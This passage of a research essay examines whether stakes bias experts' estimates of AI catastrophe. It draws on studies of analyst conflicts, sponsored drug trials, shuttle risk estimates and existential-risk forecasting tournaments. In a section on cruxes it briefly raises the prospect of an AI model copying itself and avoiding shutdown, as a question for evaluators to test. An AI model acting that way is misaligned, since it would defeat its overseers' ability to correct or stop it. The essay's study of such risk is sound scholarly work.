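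The size of the laboratory effects can be compared with the size of disagreements about AI. Suppose two people look at the same pattern, and each fears a different answer. With the average accuracy rates of 78.1% and 69.8%, the odds ratio between them is about 1.5. In the online experiment with the largest effect, it is about 2.2. A stake of that strength could turn a 1% estimate of catastrophe into 1.5% or 2%, which is far too little to explain a tenfold disagreement. However, a view about AI risk comes from many judgments, and their effects on the odds multiply. If a stake shifted the odds in six separate judgments by a factor of 1.5, always in the same direction, the combined effect would be a factor of about 11. Hour-long laboratory experiments cannot show whether professionals' biases accumulate in this way or cancel out over the years.

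## Conflicts of interest in finance, medicine and hazard assessment

Stock analysts, drug researchers and rocket engineers make judgments for years with careers and large fees at stake, conditions that laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. They are not randomly assigned to employers, so selection is again a possible explanation for differences in their judgments. But analysts and drug researchers make some judgments that others can soon check and some that they hardly can, which allows a rough comparison of how far people with a stake differ from their peers on each kind. In both fields, they differ more in summary verdicts than in some of the figures behind them. The evidence on chemical and nuclear hazards shows only that people with different employers see different risks.

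### Analysts whose banks had a deal to win

Investment banks earn fees by underwriting share offerings, or helping companies sell new shares to the public. They also employ analysts who forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy. A pessimistic report can cost the bank its fee. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000), in *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price*, retell a newspaper account of an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney who downgraded a company called Conseco. Conseco's chief executive reportedly told the bank that the company would take its business elsewhere unless the analyst recanted. Salomon had helped to manage over $7 billion of Conseco's securities the year before.

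Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied 2,400 share offerings made between 1989 and 1994 by American companies that were already publicly traded. They paired reports by analysts at the lead underwriting bank with reports on the same company by analysts at banks that had not underwritten its shares, so that differences between the two groups would not simply reflect which companies they followed.

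The table shows the averages from before the offerings. The last column gives each gap divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of answers, so that gaps in different units can be compared.

| Judgment | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% | under 0.01 |
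| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% | under 0.01 |
| Long-term growth in earnings, per year | 21.29% | 20.73% | 0.04 |
| Recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 | 0.39 |

The underwriters' analysts and the other analysts agreed about near-term earnings and differed slightly on growth, by 0.56 percentage points. Their recommendations differed much more. About 80% of the underwriters' analysts recommended "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% of the others, and under 1% of the underwriters' analysts advised selling, compared with nearly 6% of the others.

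As Lin and McNichols point out, the groups differed most on the judgments that are hardest to compare with outcomes. Annual earnings forecasts can be checked when the company reports its earnings, but a growth forecast takes five years to prove wrong, and recommendations often come without a time period or an expected return. Dechow and colleagues add that *Institutional Investor* magazine, whose rankings matter to analysts' reputations, listed the accuracy of annual earnings forecasts among its criteria but not the accuracy of long-term growth forecasts. Analysts therefore worked under conditions similar to the two in the ideal experiment, because only some of their judgments were scored.

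The growth forecasts fit this explanation less well than the recommendations do. If weak checking were the main reason for the gap, forecasts that nobody could score for five years should have differed by more than 0.04 standard deviations. Clients also care more about recommendations than about the other judgments, because recommendations tell investors directly whether the shares are worth buying, so the stake may have been larger there. And recommendations can be partly checked against later share prices. When Lin and McNichols did this, they found that investors who followed the underwriters' analysts had earned about as much as those who followed the unaffiliated ones.

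The gap could also arise because companies hire the bank whose analyst already likes them. Three years before an offering, the underwriter's analysts were 0.20 points more favourable on the five-point scale. The gap grew to 0.52 points in the last six months before the offering and shrank to 0.11 about two years after it. This rise and fall would occur if analysts were courting a client, but also if companies chose a bank when its analyst was unusually keen.

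The stock market's reaction to "hold" recommendations is better evidence of a deliberate slant. In the first year after an offering, returns over the three days around a "hold" were 2.2 percentage points lower when it came from the underwriter's analyst than when it came from an unaffiliated one. Investors seem to have read the underwriter's "hold" as a disguised "sell". Lin and McNichols argue that if selection were the only cause, investors should have responded better to unaffiliated analysts' recommendations of every grade. They found no such difference for "buy", and in the first year none for "strong buy" either. At least some of the underwriters' analysts probably held much the same views as their peers but avoided writing "sell".

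### A stake that pushes both ways

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, give a reason to doubt that the agreement on near-term earnings is proof that checking keeps people honest. Analysts who are sincerely too optimistic about a company would be expected to recommend its shares and forecast high earnings. Analysts who want to please its managers would be expected to recommend the shares but forecast slightly low earnings, so that the company looks good when it beats the forecast.

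In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar reported that the affiliated analysts with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The same stake could therefore raise a recommendation and lower a near-term forecast, so testing only for optimism would miss the bias in the forecast. Feng and McVay (2010) similarly found that analysts who wanted to win a company's favour gave too much weight to its guidance about short-term earnings. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks later gained underwriting business. These analysts accepted lower accuracy on a checkable question because pleasing the company paid better.

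This objection has less force against Lin and McNichols than against later studies. According to research cited by Baird (2017) in *Value line quarterly EPS forecast error*, managers' incentive to talk down forecasts grew in the late 1990s, after Lin and McNichols's sample ends. But Lin and McNichols's result may not hold everywhere. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts were too favourable in both their earnings forecasts and their recommendations. It compared companies the analysts' banks had underwritten with other companies the same analysts followed, so differences between the companies could explain part of the result.

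The same could happen with p(doom). If some insiders exaggerate the danger and others play it down, their average estimate may match that of outsiders even though the stake has affected every insider's estimate.

### Errors that the unaffiliated analysts shared

Dechow and colleagues compared long-term growth forecasts made around the time of 1,179 share offerings from 1981 to 1990 with what happened over the next five years.

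| Group | Forecast growth in earnings, per year | Actual growth, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead underwriter's analysts | 20.1% | 5.6% |
| Unaffiliated analysts | 15.9% | 5.7% |

The underwriters' analysts were more optimistic than the unaffiliated analysts by about 4 percentage points, although the companies they followed grew no faster. But the unaffiliated analysts were also too optimistic, by about 10 points. Comparing the two groups would reveal less than a third of the underwriters' analysts' error, because both groups made the rest. Dechow and colleagues suggest that the unaffiliated analysts may have been trying to attract underwriting clients. If so, they had a weaker version of the same stake, and treating them as neutral would hide most of the stake's effect.

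The 4-point gap is seven times the one Lin and McNichols found. Lin and McNichols suspect it is larger because Dechow and colleagues did not pair analysts who followed the same company. Both kinds of analysts overestimated growth most for fashionable companies with high expectations, and such companies made up a larger share of the underwriters' analysts' forecasts. Some of the 4 points may therefore reflect which companies each group followed.

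Dechow and colleagues also looked at whether a larger stake went with a larger bias. The lead bank's analyst forecast growth 6.5 percentage points higher for each additional 1% of the offering's value that the bank received as a fee. We would expect this pattern if fees made analysts more optimistic. However, fee size accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in forecast errors, and the team acknowledges that companies may choose the bank with the most optimistic analysts. Companies that investors expect to grow fast may also be small and new, and small offerings usually cost more to underwrite as a share of their value.

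### Companies whose earnings are hard to predict

Somnath Das, Carolyn Levine and K. Sivaramakrishnan (1998), in *Earnings Predictability and Bias in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found that analysts made more optimistic annual forecasts for companies whose earnings were less predictable. The forecasts came from Value Line, a research firm that sells subscriptions and has no banking or brokerage business, so its analysts could not have been seeking underwriting fees. *Predictability Bias in the US Equity Market* also reports that analysts' forecasts were most excessive for companies that had been hardest to predict in the past.

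Das and colleagues explain the bias by arguing that analysts flatter managers to get information from them. Analysts need this help most when a company's past earnings are a poor guide to its future ones. Access to managers is itself a stake, but it would create more bias at companies with erratic earnings because private information is worth more there. Forecasts for these companies are no harder to check, since they publish earnings on the same schedule as steady companies and an analyst who exaggerates is found out just as soon. The study therefore compares questions that differ in difficulty but not in checkability.

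Ke and Yu (2006) give some support to the flattery explanation. Analysts whose forecasts began optimistic and turned pessimistic shortly before the company announced its earnings, a sequence that suits managers, were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs. This was especially true of analysts who followed companies with hard-to-predict earnings, and it held whether or not their employer had an investment-banking business.

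Other evidence counts against flattery. In 2003, Eames and Glover found that unpredictable earnings were no longer clearly linked to optimism in Value Line's forecasts once they controlled for the level of earnings. A company that has a terrible year is hard to predict and also falls short of its forecast, so unpredictability and apparent optimism can go together without any flattery. Their 2017 paper, *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, recounts that result and examines forecasts made shortly before the end of a quarter. With the same control, they found that analysts were more pessimistic about less predictable companies, the reverse of the original pattern.

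Baird used Value Line's quarterly forecasts from 1999 to 2016 to test whether analysts flatter managers. If the analysts wanted to placate managers, they should have set the easiest targets for companies that Value Line had rated poorly. Instead, companies with a "buy" rating beat their forecasts by 2.3 cents a share on average, while those with a "sell" rating missed theirs by 6.5 cents. Baird concludes that the analysts cared more about looking right to investors, because such results make the ratings look sound. But most of that period came after a US rule of 2000 barred managers from sharing information selectively, so flattery may have been more useful to analysts in the years that Das and colleagues studied.

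Bias can also grow with uncertainty when forecasters have no obvious stake. In *An Examination of Value Line's Long-term Projection*, Szakmary, Conover and Lancaster (2008) sampled Value Line's three-to-five-year projections for large companies at four-year intervals from 1969 to 1997. Value Line predicted an average return of 20.3% a year, but investors received 10.2%. Its sales forecasts were about right, but it greatly overestimated profit margins.

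Value Line published a high and a low target price for each stock, and Szakmary and colleagues used the gap between them to measure its uncertainty. Value Line's overestimate was 5.7 percentage points a year for the fifth of stocks with the narrowest range and 16.1 points for the fifth with the widest. This pattern fits the laboratory results on vague evidence, but Value Line earned no underwriting fees from its forecasts. Finding that insiders' errors increase with uncertainty is therefore only weak evidence that their stake is responsible, unless outsiders' errors increase less.

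### What drug trials measure and what their reports conclude

A drug trial report contains measured results, such as how many patients recovered, and a written conclusion about whether doctors should use the drug. The sponsor benefits when either favors the drug, but authors have more freedom with the conclusion.

In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled earlier comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored medical studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

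The extra effect on conclusions is too small to be sure of, because the plausible ranges overlap (1.19 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions) and the two ratios come from partly different sets of studies. Most of the sponsor's advantage is already present in the results. That advantage can arise without anyone misjudging evidence, since a company can compare its drug with a weak rival treatment, or publish its successes and not its failures. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse on the usual measures of quality and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment). So a verifiable number can still favour the sponsor if the sponsor chose what to measure.

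To find out whether authors slant their conclusions, researchers need to compare each study's conclusions with its results. Lundh and colleagues found six papers that did this. Results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in unsponsored ones, with a plausible range of 0.70 to 0.98.

Bodil Als-Nielsen and colleagues (2003), in *Association of Funding and Conclusions in Randomized Drug Trials*, examined 370 trials and found a larger effect. Authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with non-profit funding and 51% of those with only commercial funding. After adjustment for how well the drug had worked and other factors, commercial funding still multiplied the odds of such a recommendation by 5.3. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 2 to 14.

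The clearest contrast comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) examined 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. Those with financial ties to a single drug company were not clearly more likely to have favourable results, but they had about five times the odds of a favourable conclusion after adjustment for other features of the studies. Here too the range is wide, from about 1.5 to 17.

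None of these studies assigned funding at random. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, sometimes because of private information, and this selection could raise the share of favourable results. It doesn't explain as easily why authors with the same results would reach different conclusions, so the last two studies are more informative than the overall ratios. The adjustment for results is rough, however, because a conclusion may properly take account of side effects, cost and convenience, and authors who work with a drug's manufacturer may know more about those.

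It is also debatable whether these conclusions are uncheckable, since a careful reader can compare them with the results a few pages earlier. But no later event can prove that a drug was not the "treatment of choice", so a researcher who calls it that runs little risk of embarrassment. The studies are better evidence of how people apply a vague standard than of how they judge questions that can never be answered.

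### Toxicologists and nuclear-waste scientists

Research on experts' perceptions of hazards is closer to the subject of AI risk, because it measures how dangerous people think something is. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the US-based Society of Toxicology and members of the public. The toxicologists disagreed sharply over whether animal studies can predict what a chemical will do to people. Those in industry generally saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities and government did.

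That difference alone can't show that employers affect judgment. People who worry about chemicals may not want to work for a company that makes them, and industrial toxicologists may know more about how factories control exposure. The survey also had no set of questions that would soon be settled, so it can't be used to measure a baseline gap.

In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science*, Slovic (1999) reports that industrial toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues in animal tests in general. But when a question described a test that had found evidence of cancer, many of them stopped regarding such tests as valid. If their confidence had come from experience with animal tests, it should not have depended on the result. A standard that shifts with the answer is typical of motivated reasoning, and selection of toxicologists by their general attitude to animal testing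 would not produce it.

There is also an innocent explanation. Cancer tests often give animals far higher doses than people encounter, so a toxicologist could reasonably doubt animal tests for cancer while trusting them for other purposes. A better survey would describe the same cancer test to everyone and vary only whether it found a tumour.

For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and waste. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. The difference remained when Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field. This rules out one simple form of selection, in which the difference arises only because industry hires more physicists and universities more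 biologists.

It does not rule out selection by political outlook or attitude to nuclear power, which could affect where a physicist chooses to work. The scientists' fields also mattered. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and more strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them. Money doesn't obviously explain this difference. Biologists study living things that radiation can harm, while physicists and engineers are more used to containing it, and each group may consider its own part of the problem the important one.

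Nuclear waste remains dangerous for thousands of years, so some questions about it are as uncheckable as any about AI. The survey shows that risk estimates vary with the employer. But it does not compare these questions with ones that would soon have an answer, so it cannot show whether estimates would vary less if someone were going to check them.

### The chance of losing a space shuttle

The largest gap in any of these fields is in estimates of the space shuttle's risk. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA managers gave the lowest. The odds ratio between the extremes is about 1,000, compared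 with around 2 at most in the laboratory experiments.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

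The order roughly fits the stake claim. The consultant had the least to lose from a high estimate, and the manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 33 times lower than NASA's engineers did. Training cannot explain that difference, although Rocketdyne's staff may have known their engines better. However, Feynman relied on a few people's answers, not a systematic survey.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep paying, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The first would be a stake affecting what managers said, and the second a lack of information. Feynman doesn't decide between them in the appendix. Selection may also have contributed, if NASA tended to promote people who were confident that the shuttle would fly.

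The way officials discussed the rubber seals in the booster rockets suggests motivated reasoning. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius. In tests, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The officials had used a respectable-looking calculation to treat a warning as reassurance, which is how Kunda thought wishes affect judgment.

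The shuttle also shows how slowly an estimate of a small probability becomes checkable. The first 24 flights returned safely. If the risk per flight was constant, that record was 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 as under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, so years of safe flights had hardly distinguished the two. After *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, the record was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the end of the programme, with two shuttles lost in 135 flights, it was about 260,000 times as likely.

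The managers' estimate was far too low even though a relevant record was available before the disaster. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes and greater care, he thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but 1 in 1,000 probably was not.

### When the vaguest judgment is also the most valuable

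Only the studies of analysts' reports and sponsored research show that the gap between people with different stakes widens when claims are harder to check. Lin and McNichols found no difference between such analysts in near-term earnings forecasts but a clear one in recommendations. Yank and colleagues found that ties to a company were reflected in papers' conclusions but not clearly in their results. Das and colleagues and Szakmary and colleagues found that forecasts became more biased as uncertainty increased, but they did not compare people with different stakes. The studies of toxicologists, nuclear-waste scientists and NASA staff found a gap on a question that is hard to check, but included no easily checked question for comparison.

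Even in the two favourable cases, the judgment that was hardest to check was also the one the payer most wanted. Companies issuing shares care more about a "buy" recommendation than about a forecast of next quarter's earnings, and drug companies want a conclusion that doctors will act on. The larger gap could come from the larger reward, the weaker check, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study judgments that matter a great deal to the payer but will soon be checked, or judgments that the payer hardly cares about and nobody will check.

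## Forecasting tournaments between superforecasters and AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a cleaner comparison than the records of banks and drug companies do. It is a fairly good test of the gap claim because the same people answered questions about AI that have since resolved and questions that nobody will be able to check, and no client wanted a particular answer to either kind. It is a poor test of the stake claim because it compared domain experts with superforecasters, not insiders with outsiders, and the institute did not measure what anyone stood to gain.

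### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

The 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters, went through four stages. They first forecast alone and then revised their forecasts in teams, writing out their reasons. The institute gave prizes for reasoning that helped others forecast better.

Rewarding accuracy was harder. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions about the years up to 2030, the organisers could wait for the answers. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own estimates and also earned points for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. If the median superforecaster put a risk at 0.4%, a participant who had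 predicted a median of 0.5% scored better than one who had predicted 5%, whatever their own estimates of the risk.

Participants could give any estimate of extinction risk without losing money, though they had to defend it to their teammates. Reciprocal scoring is used in the hope that people who understand what others think are also better judges of the world, but there is little evidence yet that this holds over decades. Participants who scored well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This might be because good judges see less danger, or because people with unusual opinions are worse at guessing ordinary ones. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting each other, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

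### What the two groups believed in 2022

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Any fall in the world's population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. For an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was several times higher. Teams with low extinction estimates argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would gain little by attacking, an argument that applies much less to a catastrophe.

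Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they show what people believed then. On the institute's 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters give nearly the same dates for AGI. Wording also made a large difference at the time. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but in a survey after the tournament gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour.

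Selection probably affected the experts more than the superforecasters. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may well have been more worried about it than other experts to begin with.

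### The score by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

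Despite the near-tie, experts consistently expected more progress than superforecasters did. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the experts were closer. They gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems reached on three well-known tests and at the mathematical olympiad, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

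In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the generalists. That might be because people who believe in a technology choose to work on it, or because their careers give them a reason to go on believing in it. Either would produce optimism about hydrogen as readily as about AI. But the AI experts' optimism brought them closer to the truth, which counts against a simple explanation based on bias. Their stakes could still have biased them towards answers that happened to be right, but better knowledge of the field would explain their forecasts just as well.

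The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and found that the correlations between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore don't show whose estimates others should defer to. If superforecasters gave low estimates because they had better judgment, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates than the rest. If experts gave high estimates because they knew more, the most accurate should have given higher ones. Neither pattern appeared. But with only 38 resolved questions and participants so close in accuracy, a modest relationship would be hard to detect.

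### Working out the difference in gaps

The table compares the probabilities the groups gave to four AI results that have since happened, one event whose outcome will be known by 2030, and extinction. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Odds ratio | Gap on a bell curve, in standard deviations |
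|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 12.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 17.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 23.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 8.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

Experts and superforecasters were further apart on extinction than on the four results that happened when the gap is measured in odds ratios, but not when it is measured in percentage points. The odds ratio for extinction was 8.1, about 2.4 times the geometric mean of 3.4 for the four results. In percentage points, the gap was only 2.6 on extinction, compared with an average of 14.9 on the four results.

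Odds ratios are the better unit for small risks, but they tend to grow as events get rarer, even when the underlying disagreement stays the same. For example, two forecasters might each picture AI's future power as a bell curve of the same width, with one curve half a standard deviation above the other. They would give probabilities of 60% and 40% that AI will pass a point midway between their two averages, an odds ratio of 2.2. For a point three standard deviations above the lower average, they would give 0.62% and 0.135%, an odds ratio of 4.6. At four standard deviations, the ratio would be 7.3, more than triple the ratio at the midpoint.

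The last column of the table allows for this by giving the distance between two such curves that would produce each pair of answers. The distance is 0.8 standard deviations for extinction and averages 0.65 for the four results. On this scale, the disagreement about extinction is only about 1.2 times the average for the four results, and no larger than the disagreement about MMLU. Nobody knows whether forecasters think about extinction using anything like a bell curve, so this measure is a check on the odds ratios, not a replacement for them. Still, much of the apparent difference in gaps could come from the rarity of extinction rather than from whether anyone can check it.

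The question about Bostrom fits the claim poorly on all three scales. It will be settled publicly by 2030, yet the groups disagreed about it more than about extinction. Perhaps eight years is too far off to make people careful. In the experiment by Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, a wait of four weeks was long enough for people to discount bad news. A simpler explanation is that the groups disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and this question depends on speed more directly than any other in the table.

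Another problem is that the first four rows cover only outcomes that happened. If AI had stalled in 2023, the rows would have used the probabilities that the same forecasts gave to much lower scores, which superforecasters presumably thought more likely than experts did. Both groups also thought the actual results were improbable, and odds ratios tend to be higher for improbable results. The gap on checkable questions may therefore look wider here than it would across a fair sample of AI questions, which would make the difference between the checkable and uncheckable gaps look too small.

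The figure for extinction is fragile as well. If the median AI expert had answered 2% instead of 3%, the odds ratio would fall from 8.1 to 5.4. Participants' background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have anchored some of their answers. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, with examples of rare events, than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts with settled views and superforecasters who are used to probabilities would be less easily swayed. That is likely, but the effect could be much smaller for them and still change their estimates substantially.

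### The gap between answers that are equally uncheckable

Forecasters were further apart on some of the questions that nobody can check than on others. If a lack of checking were what drove them apart, the gaps should have been about equal. The next table uses forecasts from the tournament and, in its last row, from the survey that followed it.

| Uncheckable question | Experts | Superforecasters | Odds ratio |
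|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Extinction through nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.4 |

The questions about catastrophe and extinction have the same deadline, but superforecasters and AI experts were much further apart on extinction, the less likely of the two. Two of the five ratios are lower than any of the ratios for AI results that have already happened.

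The forecasts on nuclear war are the tournament's strongest evidence against the claim that stakes shape AI risk estimates. Measured in odds ratios, experts and superforecasters disagreed about nuclear extinction almost as much as about extinction through AI. The announcement of the results describes AI as the subject on which they were furthest apart and nuclear war as the one on which they were closest, which is true in percentage points. Owning shares in an AI company cannot explain the disagreement about nuclear extinction. But specialists in nuclear risk do have careers that depend on people taking the danger seriously, so a broader version of the claim, in which studying any danger gives people a stake in it, could still be true.

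The survey answers suggest that much of the disagreement about AI was over timing. Respondents' median estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were 2% for AI experts and 0.225% for superforecasters, an odds ratio of 9. When the institute told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the estimates rose to 6% and 1%, and the ratio fell to 6.3. Extending the extinction deadline to 2200 reduced the ratio to 2.4. A forecast for 2200 is even harder to check than one for 2100, so if stakes shaped estimates most on questions that cannot be checked, the disagreement should have grown. Instead it shrank considerably, although only 23 AI experts answered these questions and the fall from 6.3 to 2.4 depends on a few of them.

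### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the institute paid them for persuading others. Some participants later blamed the format. Most of the discussion took place in written comments among a dozen people with anonymous usernames, and replies could take a week. If the format was the reason, the views of a smaller group with more time should have converged more.

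For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker that funded the project.

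Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything a sceptic had told them. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

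The final odds ratio of about 200 is not comparable to the tournament's 8, because the researchers chose these people for their disagreement on this question. Two groups chosen that way will usually be closer on other questions. The same caution applies to the 2022 tournament's finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, since sorting people by their fear of AI guarantees a wide gap on extinction but not on questions such as the price of computer chips.

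The points on which the two sides agreed are more informative, because the selection can't have produced that agreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some severe outcome over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or leaving people miserable, and the concerned gave 40%. The odds ratio between those estimates is 1.6, and nobody now alive will see the question settled. The two sides differed on timing. The concerned participants' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

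### Looking for evidence that would settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, which are questions that usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as relevant. The researchers give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If the event happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it must be if the person's beliefs are consistent. Learning the answer to such a question is between 5% and 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe happens.

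One of the participants' best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics said a positive finding would worry them because it would confirm by experiment what they had heard only as theory, while concerned participants said years without one would reassure them. But the researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

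The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the project that if one question could do much to close a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The two sides had similar expectations for the years up to 2030 but differed about what would come afterwards, so most of what happens by 2030 will be compatible with both views.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk. The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. But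 even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, was only 6.3% as informative as knowing for certain whether extinction would happen.

The experts and the superforecasters also looked for different evidence. Superforecasters would respond mainly to concrete harm, such as an AI system freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. Experts put more weight on how capable AI became and on whether anyone had aligned it, meaning made it reliably pursue what its developers intend. Because of this difference, the two groups can see the same events over a decade and still disagree as much as before. The samples were small, and McCaslin and colleagues say that because all their experts were worried and all their superforecasters fairly sceptical, they can't tell whether the differences come from views about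 risk, professional training or something else.

### Stakes, worldviews and the fear of embarrassment

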